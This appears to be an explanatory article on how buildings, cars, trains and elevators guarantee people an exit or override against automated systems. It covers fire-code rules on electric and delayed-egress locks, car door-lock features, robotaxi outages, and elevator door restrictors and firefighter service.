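# Guaranteed human exit and override in buildings, vehicles and care settings run by automated systems

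## What exits and overrides are, and what automation changes

Automated systems lock and unlock doors, drive cars, run trains, heat rooms and monitor patients. The people inside sometimes need to act against what such a system is doing, whether to get out, make it stop or make it move. An exit route is the whole path from where a person is to a safe place. An override is a control that lets a person make a system do something, or stop doing it, against its automatic decision. For example, a driver can cancel cruise control by touching the brake pedal.

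An override that opens a door does not guarantee a safe way out. In March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. A police officer said the doors could be opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026).

### The basic terms

US workplace law defines an exit route as a "continuous and unobstructed path of exit travel" from any point in a workplace to a place of safety. eCFR's *§ 1910.34 Coverage and definitions*, part of the online text of the federal regulations, gives the example of an office building with a fifth-floor corridor, a stairway behind fire-resistant walls, and a door at the bottom that leads outside. Because fire or smoke can block any single route, OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, a summary of the rules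 by the US workplace safety regulator, calls for at least two in most workplaces, as far apart as is practical. These regulations do not cover vessels or vehicles, such as cars and trains.

Free egress means that a person can open an exit door from inside at once, without a key, a code or special knowledge. For example, a hotel guest needs a card to enter their room but only has to turn the handle to leave. OSHA requires free egress on workplace exit routes and forbids devices or alarms on exit doors that could restrict emergency use if they fail. An employer may lock an exit door from the inside only in mental, penal or correctional facilities, and only if supervisors are continuously on duty and there is a plan for getting the occupants out.

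Electric locks come in two kinds, and their names mislead many people. A fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power, as when an electromagnet holding a door shut loses its current. A fail-secure lock stays locked from the outside when it loses power. In a blackout, for example, an office's card reader stops working, but anyone inside can still leave by turning the handle. Both terms usually describe the outside of the door, as iDigHardware (2022), a website on door hardware and building codes, explains, and most products of either kind let people leave freely. Fail-secure locks are much more common where a lock controls only who comes in, since a fail-safe lock on an outside door would leave the building open in every power cut. Where a lock can keep people in, model building codes typically require it to be fail-safe. This includes delayed-egress locks, which open a set number of seconds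 after someone pushes on the door.

An interlock blocks an action until a condition is met. A microwave oven, for example, stops as soon as someone opens its door. According to *Microwave Ovens*, a page by the FDA, the US agency that regulates them, every oven must have two independent interlocks and a monitor that stops the oven if one or both fail. The direction of an interlock matters. On a train it works the other way, keeping the doors shut while the train is moving.

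The FDA's second interlock is useful only if it still works after a fault disables the first. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one fault disables both a system and the backup meant to protect people from it. A household that needs a mains-powered cordless phone to report a power cut has this problem. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the international electrical vocabulary, defines the term more broadly, as failures of several items that would otherwise be considered independent, resulting from a single cause. It notes that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective.

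Overrides differ in how much they depend on the system they override. A guaranteed override works regardless of what the automated system detects, decides or recommends. One example is the cord that disconnects a garage door from its motor. The cord is also a manual release, which is a mechanical control that opens a door without electrical power or software. A conditional override works only under a stated condition. For example, pressing "stop" on a washing machine in mid-cycle does not unlock the door until the drum is still and the water has drained.

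### Three ways a system can hold a person

A person who pushes on a door that will not open often cannot tell what is holding it shut. The cause matters because a remedy that works for one can be useless for another.

The system may have failed. In cars with electronic door latches, the inside handle is a switch that doesn't work without power. Lexus tells owners to pull the lever twice if this happens, which operates a mechanical release. The release works because it shares nothing with the part that failed.

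The system may also be working correctly and following a fixed rule. *Railway applications*, a technical standard for train doors, defines a "released door" as one that can act on passengers' commands. A door is released only when the driver or crew has given the release command and the train is moving very slowly. Until then, the passenger's button has no effect, regardless of who presses it or why. A railway can publish such a rule, and people can learn it and argue about it before anyone boards, but the rule can fail in situations its writers did not foresee.

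The third possibility is that the system has determined that staying is safer. Many new Lexus cars have Safe Exit Assist, which uses the blind-spot sensors to detect vehicles or cyclists coming up from behind. If it detects one, it disables the door switch, gives visible and audible alerts, and unlocks the door once the road is clear. Lexus believes this could prevent 95% of the accidents that happen when someone opens a door at the wrong time. The danger to cyclists is real, but the figure is a manufacturer's estimate for its own product. An occupant who disagrees with the system can still open the door by pressing the button three times within two seconds or holding it for three seconds, though Lexus says it cannot recommend doing so.

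Such a judgement can go wrong in two ways. The sensors may report a vehicle that is not there, or they may correctly report a cyclist while the cabin is filling with smoke, which a blind-spot sensor does not detect. The second error is harder for designers because better traffic sensors do not fix it. The system is already right about the cyclist, but the smoke gives the occupant a better reason to get out.

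The border between rule and judgement is blurred. Kia's *Safe Exit Assist linked to Electronic child safety lock*, a page of an owner's manual, describes a similar function that blocks the release of the rear child lock when the car is moving at less than 2 mph and a vehicle approaches from behind at more than 4 mph. This is a rule as written, but to a passenger in the back seat it is a judgement, because the outcome depends on an estimate of danger at that moment, which the passenger can neither predict nor check. With a large learned model, even the manufacturer may have no list of thresholds to print.

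One kind of holding can also lead to another, as when a failure triggers a rule. The Wuhan taxis stopped where they were because a lost connection to the cloud triggered a programmed "minimum risk" response, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026).

A fail-safe lock protects people only against loss of power. If the power is on and the software is keeping the door shut, the lock stays locked, as designed. A mechanical release that bypasses the software works in both cases, unless an interlock blocks it too.

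### Four things a person may want to override

A closed door is the most familiar case and often the easiest to engineer, because a spring, a lever and a latch are enough.

People may also need an override to stop motion. A passenger may want a vehicle to stop, or a worker may want to stop a machine before it reaches someone's arm. Stopping usually means removing power or applying a brake, so an engineer can build a control for it that works even when the software fails. But stopping can replace one danger with another, as when a car halts on a fast road.

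In cases of lack of motion, the person needs the vehicle to move, as the passengers in Wuhan did. This is the hardest of the four to guarantee. Opening a door or stopping a wheel takes control away from the machine, but getting a car to the roadside requires working motors, steering and brakes, and a person or program able to use them, which no simple handle can supply. Designers can include a simpler backup way of driving or arrange for someone to come and move the vehicle, but either can also fail.

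The last is a hazard in the room itself, such as heat or gas. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reported that in August 2022 an electricity company in Colorado locked 22,000 customers out of their own thermostats for hours during what it called an energy emergency. One customer found his thermostat fixed at 78 or 79°F on a 90-degree day, and some people reported 88°F indoors. The customers had joined the programme voluntarily, and the same man said he could normally override such messages, but this time he could not. An override that works on ordinary days but not in an emergency is conditional, even if people have come to rely on it.

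Nobody in Colorado was locked in, and a healthy adult with somewhere to go could reasonably leave. But leaving is a poor remedy for a baby or for someone who cannot get out of bed. It can also be urgent, because some fire systems flood a server room with gas that displaces oxygen, and a person inside may have less than a minute to leave or hold off the discharge. People therefore need control over the hazard even when an exit is guaranteed.

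People sometimes improvise an override. When an Amazon cloud outage in October 2025 left internet-connected beds stuck upright or heating at full blast, one owner unplugged the bed, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*. That worked because the plug was within reach, but people in an office tower have no such plug for its heating and ventilation.

### Who holds the override

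Occupants are already inside, so they can smell smoke, feel heat or notice chest pain before any sensor reports it, and they need no connection to anyone else. But an occupant may be four years old, drunk, confused or playing a prank, and opening a door can endanger other people. Occupants also don't always control the exit. In the Kia, pressing the child-lock button a second time within ten seconds of the warning unlocks the rear doors despite the approaching traffic, on the assumption that whoever pressed it has checked the road. That button is separate from the rear door handle, so a passenger in the back may depend on someone else to press it.

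Staff on the spot can look at the situation, talk to the people in it and help those who cannot help themselves. OSHA's exception for locked facilities depends on their presence. Staff can also be given the power to override another person's override. A recommendation from an Australian inquiry, kept in a database by the natural hazards research centre BNHCRC, describes how this could work on a train. When a passenger pulls the emergency door release, an alarm sounds in the guard's compartment and a delay begins. The guard first tries to speak to the passenger over the intercom, then cancels the release if there is no emergency. This design could prevent every automatic system on the train from overriding the passenger while still allowing the guard to do so. It is easy to confuse a guarantee that software cannot override a person with a guarantee that other people cannot.

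A remote operator is a person at a distance who can talk to occupants and may advise or command the system. Remote operation is economically attractive because one operator can serve many vehicles or buildings. But the operator knows only what cameras and microphones transmit, and can do nothing when the link is down or the line is busy. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reported that one passenger's calls from the car were repeatedly cut off.

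Emergency services have tools, training and legal authority, but they arrive last. Some codes give them an override in advance. Since its 2024 edition, the International Building Code, a model code for US states and cities, has required fail-safe locks on stairwell doors to unlock on a signal from the fire command centre or, in buildings without one, from a single point inside the main entrance (iDigHardware, 2012, since updated). These locks must also release on a fire alarm or a loss of power. For ordinary fail-secure doors, *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin for the buildings of the US National Institutes of Health, describes emergency crews using a key or, failing that, forcing the door. Either method eventually gets people out, but they can wait longer if a battery has died than if there is a fire.

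### What AI adds

Automatic doors and driverless trains have existed for decades, and the older ones mostly followed rules that someone could write on a page. AI systems assess each case as it comes. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes driverless cars, now in 15 US cities, that keep meeting situations they have no script for. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that such a car generally stops and requests remote help when its software is uncertain. Stopping is a sensible default for one car on a quiet street, but it also leaves the passenger stationary.

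A second change is that whole fleets and buildings depend on one service. Suppose a remote operator looks after 50 cars, and each needs help 1% of the time. If the cars get into difficulty independently, an average of 0.5 cars need help at any moment. If one event affects them all, 50 need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened the traffic lights, and so many Waymo cars requested confirmation from staff that a backlog built up, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also took down mobile networks. It may therefore have been a common-cause failure, in which a single fault both creates the need for help and cuts the connection used to provide it. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some stalled cars were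 blocking others, and that a remote assistance system that treats every car as independent may make it hard to work out which to move first.

Automation can also remove the staff who deal with unexpected problems. Bus drivers and ward nurses put right much of what a fixed rule fails to foresee, without anyone writing it down. A robotaxi has no staff on board, so when a rider falls asleep, firefighters may open the door to check on him, as in The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026). Without staff, the override falls to the occupant, the remote operator or the emergency services. If the remote link also fails, the occupant has only the controls the designer provided until help arrives.

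Giving occupants controls that always work will lead to some harm. Sooner or later someone will press the button three times and open the door into a cyclist, and a patient with dementia will walk out into a freezing night. Letting the system's judgement prevail will also harm people, when the software is mistaken or when it is right about the traffic but has no data on the smoke. Fire codes, railways, carmakers and hospitals have balanced these risks quite differently, mostly before the judgement came from an AI. Which overrides should work even when the system judges them unsafe?

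## Fire exits and electrically locked doors

Fire codes have long required that the person inside be able to open an ordinary exit door, whatever anyone else thinks of their reasons. The rule followed fires in which people died at doors that someone had locked on purpose, often to protect stock or ticket sales. Owners still want to protect those things, and most of the rules on electrically locked doors try to let them do so without trapping anyone.

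### From locked exits to the panic bar

On 30 December 1903, a fire during a holiday matinee at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago killed about 600 people. The theatre had plenty of exits, but curtains hid some, staff had locked others, and some had European lever bolts that few in the audience knew how to work. Locked gates also blocked stairs from the upper levels, to stop people with cheap tickets from moving to better seats.

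The Triangle factory fire in New York killed 146 garment workers on 25 March 1911. On the ninth floor, the door to one of the two staircases was locked. The owners had workers leave by the other side, where a watchman could check their bags for stolen cloth. New York law already forbade locking factory doors during working hours. Prosecutors charged the owners with manslaughter. The judge told the jurors to convict only if the owners had known the door was locked at that moment, and the jury acquitted them.

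A ban on locking doors works only if people obey it every day, and owners who worried about theft had a reason to break it. Panic hardware reduced this conflict by letting anyone inside leave through a door that stays locked to people outside. Carl Prinzler, an Indianapolis hardware salesman, had planned to attend the Iroquois matinee but missed it. He and the architect Henry DuPont developed a bar across the inside of the door that pulls back the latch when anyone presses it. The Vonnegut Hardware Company began selling it in 1908.

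The bar has to work for people who aren't thinking about how to use it. CFPA Europe's *Panic & emergency exit devices* (2022), a guideline from Europe's fire protection associations, describes several people rushing to a door in darkness or smoke. The first to arrive may push on the door instead of the bar, so the latch must still release while the people behind are putting pressure on the door. In laboratories and electrical substations, where conditions can turn dangerous quickly, installers can mount the device vertically so someone crawling can reach it.

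The Triangle fire also led the US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) to set up a committee on safety to life, whose work grew into NFPA 101, the Life Safety Code. According to iDigHardware, that code and the International Building Code (IBC) generally require that people be able to leave through a door with a single motion and without a key, tool or special knowledge. The US workplace rule, 29 CFR 1910.36, is similar.

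CFPA Europe's *Security Guidelines for Safe Emergency Exit Doors in Non Residential/Domestic Premises* (2024) rejects locking an exit and keeping the key beside it in a glass-fronted box, because the key may be missing, the box may hold the wrong one, and smoke may hide the box or the keyhole. Someone may also copy the key, which makes the door less secure.

"Special knowledge" is harder to define. OSHA (1973) accepted a knob, handle or other simple device in place of a panic bar if the way to operate it was "obvious even in darkness". Johns-Manville's research building in Denver had an electronic device that people had to press before the panic bar would work. OSHA (1981) ruled that this violated the intent of the exit rule, since employees in a smoke-filled room might not find the device and would be trapped at the door. The company could still have the bar send a signal to a security monitor,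 as long as the signal did not delay anyone's exit.

### Electric locks that open at once

An electromagnetic lock has no mechanical latch for a panic bar to pull back. It holds a steel plate on the door for as long as current flows. SDC's *Delayed Egress Locking Systems*, a white paper by an American lock manufacturer, lists models that hold with 650 to 1,650 pounds of force. Nobody can be expected to push a door open against that force, so the action a person takes to leave has to cut the current.

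*Doors in the means of egress*, an explainer from the International Code Council, which publishes the IBC, describes two ways the code permits electrically locked doors to unlock without a delay. With sensor release, a sensor near the door detects someone approaching and the electronics unlock it, often without the person noticing that there was a lock. With hardware release, the panic bar or lever contains a switch that directly cuts power to the lock when someone pushes the bar or turns the lever. The 2018 edition of the code allows both kinds in every type of building except high-hazard ones, such as those storing explosives.

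A sensor can miss someone, and the electronics behind it can fail. The code therefore requires a manual device near a sensor-release door, such as a push button, that interrupts the power directly. If the button only sent a request to the same controller, a single fault could disable both the sensor release and the button. With hardware release, people also don't have to look for anything, because they reach for the bar or lever anyway and moving it opens the lock.

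### Delayed egress

Delayed egress is an exception to the rule that a door opens at once. The International Code Council says it is commonly used to reduce theft from shops and to warn hospital staff that someone is trying to leave. The model codes allow it only in buildings protected throughout by sprinklers or by automatic smoke or heat detection.

Suppose a customer in a shop wants to leave by the back door, and the lock has the standard 15-second delay.

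1. At 0 seconds she pushes on the bar. A push of 15 pounds must be enough, and she may have to keep it up for as long as 3 seconds, so that a trolley bumping the door does not set it off. Before 2015 the IBC allowed only 1 second.
2. By 3 seconds, an alarm sounds at the door and the countdown begins. The code text in iDigHardware's *WWYD delayed egress pull station* (2019) calls this an "irreversible process". Letting go of the bar does not stop it.
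3. By 18 seconds, the lock releases. She pushes again and the door opens immediately. If the local code official has approved a 30-second delay, this happens by 33 seconds.
4. The delay stays off until someone resets it by hand. Some codes before 2000 let the lock re-arm itself once the door had closed, but the current rule means that someone has to go to the door and find out what happened.

A sign next to the bar must read "PUSH UNTIL ALARM SOUNDS. DOOR CAN BE OPENED IN 15 SECONDS." Without it, she might give up after one second and look for another exit. The codes also require emergency lighting on her side of the door.

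Pushing on a delayed door has to start its timer. iDigHardware describes a door at Bogotá airport with a sign telling people to press a button to start the timer, but the site's writer did not know where the button was. US model codes would not allow this door, which has much the same flaw as the Denver door.

In a fire, the door should open sooner. Suppose a fire starts in the stockroom and a worker reaches the back door 20 seconds later, before any detector has responded. She faces the same delay as the customer, so she may have to wait until 38 seconds after the fire started. If the fire detection system triggers the release at 30 seconds, the delay ends then. If the building has sprinklers but no fire detection system, and the first sprinkler opens at 120 seconds, people who arrive after that can leave without waiting. The lock also releases if it loses power.

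Pulling a manual fire alarm may not unlock the door for the worker. A reader's comment on iDigHardware explains that the codes do not require these alarms to release the lock, since a shoplifter could use one to get out. The same reader believes that locks need not respond to smoke detectors if they already respond to sprinklers, which usually react later than smoke detectors. The site's author suggested that the 15-second delay might be over before the sprinklers react. NFPA's wording is more specific than the IBC's and calls for release by the sprinklers, no more than one heat detector, or no more than two smoke detectors.

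The timer therefore also lets people out in emergencies that a fire detector would not pick up, such as a violent customer or a gas leak. For the same reason, CFPA Europe says that a fire alarm should never be the only way to unlock an electric exit door without a key or access card. Fifteen seconds is still a long time for someone running from an attacker. SDC acknowledges that its delay locks are not designed for shootings, and offers an optional input that lets authorised staff release them at once.

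A lock designed to release when it loses power may stay locked in a blackout if it has a backup battery. The model codes do not directly address whether such a battery is allowed. In an earlier version of its comparison, iDigHardware advises against giving the lock its own battery. After a power cut, the lock and the fire alarm would be running on separate supplies, and the alarm might not release the lock properly. Unusually, an independent backup is less safe here than letting the lock lose power when the alarm does.

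The IBC bars delayed egress from high-hazard buildings, most schools and most places of assembly, such as theatres. Since 2018 it has made exceptions for secondary exits from courtrooms with sprinklers, and for classroom doors that serve fewer than 50 people, because of concern that young children or pupils with special needs may run off. An airport terminal counts as a place of assembly, so delay locks there typically need special approval. The bans make sense if a delay is most dangerous where a crowd may form. If one person reaches a door every second, 18 people may be pressing against it when it opens.

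NFPA's codes are less strict. They allow the locks in any building whose contents are low or ordinary hazard, with some exceptions, including the main entrance of a place of assembly and the doors to airport jetways. SDC's white paper nevertheless lists jetways as a typical use.

The codes also differ on how many delayed doors one exit path can have. The IBC allows one in most buildings. In institutions such as hospitals and nursing homes, it allows two, with a combined delay of at most 30 seconds. NFPA sets no limit for most types of building, so three 15-second doors in a row could hold someone for up to 54 seconds, including the time spent pushing on them.

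All of this is hard to reconcile with the workplace rule that exit doors must open from the inside at all times. OSHA resolves the conflict by accepting compliance with the exit-route provisions of the 2009 edition of either NFPA 101 or the International Fire Code, both of which permit delayed egress.

### Europe's longer delays and supervised desk

Europe has separate standards for mechanical and electrical exits. EN 1125 covers panic bars, for crowds who may not know the building. EN 179 covers levers and push pads, for places where staff have been trained to use them. CEN's *Building hardware* (2015), better known as EN 13637, covers electrically controlled exits. US codes require a single operation to release the door, but EN 13637 allows up to two and notes that a person might need to know this beforehand.

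One of those operations can be pressing a button. CFPA Europe accepts this where few people are present, and says the button should be green, easy to see, within half a metre of the door and 0.9 to 1.2 metres above the floor. Pressing it must cut the current to the lock. For large groups of people who don't know the building, CFPA Europe recommends a panic bar as the trigger.

DHF's *Enhancing Building Safety*, a guide from a British trade body for door makers, describes the standard's three grades of delay. Grade 0 has no delay, and in tests the lock must release within 100 milliseconds, according to CDVI's *EN13637 what installers need to know*, a guide by an access-control company. Grade 1 has a 15-second delay, the same as the usual American one. Grade 2 has a "double time delay" of up to 180 seconds, which is twelve times the usual American delay and six times the longest American delay.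 A fire can engulf a modern furnished room less than five minutes after the first flame, so a three-minute wait could use up most of the time available.

The double delay has two stages, and the standard sets separate conditions for starting the second. CFPA Europe describes a central panel, supervised by authorised personnel, from which staff can operate this delay or put a door into "denied exit" mode, in which it does not open when a countdown ends. DHF says denied exit is available only with a Grade 2 system linked to central management, and gives the example of staff closing off an escape route that has become dangerous.

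The argument for letting the desk control the door is that its staff may know of a danger the occupant doesn't, such as smoke in the staircase behind it. A loudspeaker warning would tell the occupant about the smoke and still leave them free to choose, which matters because they may know, when the staff don't, that the room behind them is on fire. Denied exit removes that choice, so people are safe only if whoever is at the desk is paying attention and understands the situation correctly.

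EN 13637 puts some limits on these features. CEN leaves regulators in each country to decide whether, and how far, to allow delayed and denied exit. Systems must always keep to the principle of fail-safe release, even when the building is empty. CFPA Europe says that the failure of a single component, including one in the central panel, must not affect the door's immediate release. CDVI adds that anyone installing a delay must first carry out a risk assessment, display a countdown, and provide a way to release the door instantly. This can be done through the access-control software or with something like a key switch, but a release that only staff can use doesn't help someone who is alone at the door.

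The law varies by country. CDVI says the standard is voluntary in the UK and most of the EU but mandatory in Ireland, where the delay remains optional. ASSA ABLOY, a lock manufacturer, says on its page *EU standard 13637* that in Germany the building authority must approve functions that go beyond the older national test rules. In Switzerland, too, the authorities decide when a delay is acceptable. Frei and Link, in *Securing escape doors more effectively against misuse*, say permanent blocking is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when part of a building is being modified.

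### Was chaining a good reason for the delay?

SDC's white paper explains how the American delay came about. Before 1981, an emergency exit could have a latch and an alarm, but nothing to stop people from leaving immediately. This gave owners little security, and it was "not uncommon" to find exits illegally chained or padlocked at certain times of day. A 1981 change to NFPA 101 allowed a 15-second delay, and in 1985 SDC patented a lock that used it. The company sells these locks, so it has an interest in this version of events. But CEN's introduction to EN 13637 gives a similar reason, saying that the standard offers more security to avoid unsafe methods such as "additional padlocks and chains". Neither document gives figures for how many owners chained their doors or how many stopped.

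A delayed door is better than a chained one, which may never open for someone without the key. But the 1981 change also applied to owners who did not use chains. Suppose 10 of 100 shops chain their back doors and 90 leave them free to open. After the change, 6 of the 10 install delay locks, and so do 30 of the 90. Six doors are now much safer and 30 are slightly more dangerous. Whether people are safer overall depends on how often they need those 30 doors in an emergency that sets off no detector.

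The change did not end chaining. J. J. Keller's *Exit strategy* (2025) describes a Wisconsin shop where inspectors in December 2021 found exit doors secured from the inside with a bike lock and a board. Managers said they often did this while employees were present because the doors needed repairs to close properly. A delay lock would not have solved that problem, since it also works only on a door that closes.

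An owner can also leave the door free to open and fit it with an alarm. DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers, recommends electrical contacts that set off a siren or a light, or alert a central desk, when someone opens an exit. It says this can reduce or even stop misuse. SDC would reply that American owners already had alarms before 1981 and some still used chains. But adding a 15-second delay before the door opens may not help much. *Minding our museums*, in Canadian Consulting Engineer, says such delays give staff no time to respond but make it likely that witnesses will notice someone leaving. A siren also attracts witnesses' attention, although a delay gives them longer to see a thief well enough to describe them later.

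The argument from chaining also gives no reason to stop at 15 seconds. If some owners still chain their doors, the same reasoning supports a delay of 30 seconds, or 180. CEN started from the same worry about padlocks, and its standard allows three minutes. The limit has to be based on how long people can safely wait at a door, not on how badly owners want to lock it.

### Delaying people without deciding for them

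The American rule is easier to defend than the chains because the lock may delay people but still lets them leave. It cannot distinguish someone stealing a coat from someone running from an attacker, and it opens for both. In this sense, delayed egress is a slow but guaranteed override.

Suppose the shop installs an AI camera system, and it estimates a 99% chance that the woman at the back door is a thief. The system can call a guard or play a recorded warning, but it cannot pause or restart the countdown, because the process is irreversible once she has pushed for long enough. If the system is wrong and she is in danger, she still gets out within 18 seconds.

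The codes let automatic systems act on these doors only to open them sooner. A motion sensor can unlock a door and a smoke detector can end a delay, but neither can lengthen the wait. A false fire alarm may therefore let a thief escape, but an undetected fire delays the occupant by no more than the length of the timer. This rule matters more than the accuracy of any one detector because it limits the harm when a detector is wrong.

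Bad wiring can remove the 15-second limit. SDC warns that in some installations a motion sensor overrides the release function or an after-hours switch turns it off. The door may then stay locked indefinitely, even though the sign still says it will open in 15 seconds.

Denied exit in Europe openly breaks the principle, since someone at a desk can decide that the occupant must stay. Controlled egress in health units also breaks it, since patients cannot open the doors themselves. In both cases the codes rely on people to make the decision. CFPA Europe's definition of the desk includes supervision by authorised staff, so an owner who had building-management software run it would be removing people the definition requires.

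## Elevators, where passengers are kept inside

Passengers in an elevator stalled between floors usually cannot open the doors and climb out. Engineers design elevators this way because the shaft may be many storeys deep, while the inside of a stalled car is normally safe. The main rules in the US and Canada come from a joint code, ASME A17.1/CSA B44. Its latest edition, from 2025, applies mostly to new elevators, according to ANSI's *ASME A17.1-2025*. Many older elevators therefore follow earlier rules.

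### How the doors keep people in

An elevator has two sets of doors. The car door travels with the car, and each floor has a landing door, which the code calls a hoistway door because it closes off the shaft. An interlock should keep the landing door locked when no car is behind it, and stop the motor from driving the car unless that door is closed and locked.

A door restrictor prevents passengers from opening the car door more than 4 inches when the car is outside the "unlocking zone", a short distance above and below each landing. Inside the zone, passengers can slide the doors open by hand if the door motor has no power. This may take up to 75 pounds of force, according to *What's New in ASME A17.1 CSA B44* (2023), a summary by Ontario's safety regulator, TSSA. That is five times the force needed to start the timer on an American delayed-egress door, and a frail passenger might not manage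 it.

The code has reduced the maximum unlocking zone for passenger elevators from 18 inches to 7. Under the old limit, passengers in a car that stopped 12 inches above a landing might have been able to open the doors and step down. Now they have to wait, even though a rescue crew would probably take them out through the same doors.

The code forbids restrictors, unlike fail-safe locks, from relying on electricity to hold the door, since a power cut would then free the door over an open shaft. If a restrictor needs power to release the door at a landing, it must have a backup supply that lasts at least an hour. Once the backup runs out, even passengers whose car is level with a floor may need someone to let them out. People outside the car must be able to open its door without special tools.

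Restrictors can fail too. TSSA cites reports that some did not lock properly, and the 2019 edition of the code added endurance tests of 960,000 cycles.

### Why climbing out is dangerous

If a car stops with its floor 3 feet above a landing, a 3-foot gap under the car opens into the shaft. A passenger who slides out feet first can easily swing into it. If the car stops below the landing, the passenger has to climb up through a narrow opening and could be crushed if the car moves. Unlike a passenger, a rescue crew can cut and lock off the power before anyone climbs out.

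On 5 June 1990, a hotel bellman was alone in a service elevator when it stalled near the 19th floor. According to OSHA's *Employee killed in fall down elevator shaft*, he used the emergency phone to ask for help, and when he called again about 15 minutes later, he was told it was on the way. Even so, before the mechanic arrived, he apparently forced open both sets of doors, slid out on his stomach and tried to jump down to the landing. He missed and fell to his death down the open shaft, coming to rest at the level of the 7th floor.

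The main purpose of restrictors is to prevent such attempts, according to TDLR's *Elevator Door Restrictors Required Statewide* (2011), a notice from the Texas regulator. Since 1998, Alberta has required new elevators to have either restrictors or long "apron" guards, according to AEDARSA's *Elevator Car Door Restrictors* (2021), a bulletin from the province's elevator safety body. An apron is a plate that hangs below the car floor and covers the gap. It makes climbing out less dangerous without preventing it. But a 21-inch apron, the shortest the A17.1 code allows on some elevators, would still leave 15 inches of a 3-foot gap open, and a much longer one may not fit in the pit when the car is at the lowest floor.

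It is hard to tell how many lives restrictors save. McCann and Zaleski (2006), in *Deaths and Injuries Involving Elevators and Escalators*, counted 68 Americans who died as elevator passengers at work between 1992 and 2003. Of these, 41 died in falls, nearly all into shafts. In 18 cases a door had opened with no car behind it, a landing door failure that a restrictor on the car could not prevent. They also counted 56 deaths of passengers not at work between 1997 and May 2006. In one injury case, a man in Mobile, Alabama, apparently pried elevator doors open and fell four floors, though he may have been on a landing rather than in a stalled car. Their categories do not separate deaths while climbing out from deaths in other falls, or show how many people were harmed while waiting.

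### The call and the rescue

Elevators give passengers a way to call for help instead of an exit. The 2019 edition of the code, reproduced in Avire's *Section 2.27.1*, requires a button in the car that connects passengers to authorised people who can act. If nobody acknowledges the call within 45 seconds, the system must redirect it to another location. The system must not send the call to an automated answering system, which seems to rule out AI agents as well as recorded menus.

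The people who answer elevator emergency calls must be able to see the whole floor of the car on video and exchange messages with passengers who cannot hear or speak. They can also display a message that help is coming. The system must check its own phone line at least once a day and have enough backup power for four hours of communication. Guidance from the City of Santa Clara, California, also requires calls to go to trained operators at a location that is staffed at all times. Europe has a separate standard, EN 81-28, for alarms in passenger lifts.

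The A17.1 code also requires ventilation and lighting inside the car. Both make waiting more bearable, so passengers have less reason to try the doors.

ASME's *Guide for Emergency Personnel* (2015), written by the engineering society behind the code, describes what rescuers should do. They tell the passengers that they are safe and should not try to leave, and ask how many people are inside, whether anyone has a medical problem, and whether the lights are on. The preferred solution is to bring the car to a landing, for instance by turning the fire recall key in the lobby. If that fails, they lock off the power and choose a method according to where the car has stopped:

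- Within 3 feet of a landing, they open the doors and help people out one at a time, using a stepladder if necessary. If the car is above the landing, they block the gap beneath it with a ladder, a stretcher or even a solid piece of furniture.
- Farther away, they usually go in through the hatch in the roof. Rescuers on safety lines lower a ladder into the car and attach each passenger to a line before bringing them up to the floor above.

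The code requires an elevator's roof hatch to open from the top of the car. The 2019 edition also permits a lock inside the car that opens only with a restricted key, so passengers cannot let themselves out through the hatch.

Many newer elevators also have no emergency stop switch that passengers can use. ASME describes cars in which the switch needs a key, sits behind a locked panel or is missing. Since 2004 the code has put a stop switch on the firefighters' panel, behind a locked cover. Losing access to the switch may be less serious than it seems, because a passenger who stops a car between floors is still stuck inside. Someone who wants to get out of a moving car is usually better off pressing the button for the next floor.

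### What the firefighters' key can do

In a fire, passengers first lose control of the elevator (Phase I in the code), and then a firefighter gets control of it (Phase II).

A smoke detector in an elevator lobby, machine room or shaft can start Phase I, as can a key switch in the main lobby. Cars moving away from the exit floor reverse at or before the next floor without opening their doors, and cars standing at other floors close their doors and leave. Once a car moves off, its "door open" button and any stop switch no longer work. Door sensors that smoke could confuse also stop working, since they might otherwise hold the doors open on a burning floor. Mechanical sensors, which reverse the door when it touches someone, may stay on. When the car reaches the exit floor, it opens its doors and stays there.

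If the detector on the main exit floor is the first to go off, the cars go to an alternate floor. Later smoke alarms cannot redirect them, because smoke spreads and a later alarm does not reliably show where the fire started. Firefighters can still send the cars to the main exit floor after checking that it is safe. A car in hospital service stays under its operator's control during Phase I.

In Phase II, a firefighter rides in the car and operates it with a key:

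1. Turning the key to "ON" gives the firefighter control but does not move the car.
2. The firefighter selects a floor and holds down the "close" button until the doors have shut. On the way up, the firefighter makes several stops to check the shaft for smoke and water, including one two floors below the fire.
3. At the chosen floor, the doors stay shut until the firefighter presses "open". Letting go before they are fully open makes them close again, so a firefighter who sees smoke through the gap can shut it out by releasing the button.
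4. Turning the key to "HOLD" keeps the car at the floor with its doors open, so that nobody can take it while the firefighter is away. Turning it to "OFF" sends it back to the recall floor.

The key therefore suspends automatic door movement and ordinary passenger calls. In New York City, it also suspends overload protection, which normally keeps an overloaded car at the floor with its doors open. Under the city Department of Buildings' *Promulgation Details for 1 RCNY 3610-03* (2022), no device that measures load may prevent either phase.

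The key does not let a firefighter drive the car with its doors open, because the shaft is as dangerous to a firefighter as to anyone else. A 1973 supplement to the code allowed driving with open doors through a "BYPASS" position that disabled the door interlocks while the car travelled down. The next supplement removed that position, and ASME says owners whose elevators still have it should be advised to deactivate it because it is dangerous.

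### Using elevators to leave a fire

Some tall buildings now have elevators designed for evacuation, which partly reverses the long-standing advice never to use an elevator in a fire. McColl's *Update on Emergency Use of Elevators* (2020) reported that two buildings in San Francisco had them and that others were under construction. McColl works for the elevator maker Otis and chairs the ASME committee on emergency operations.

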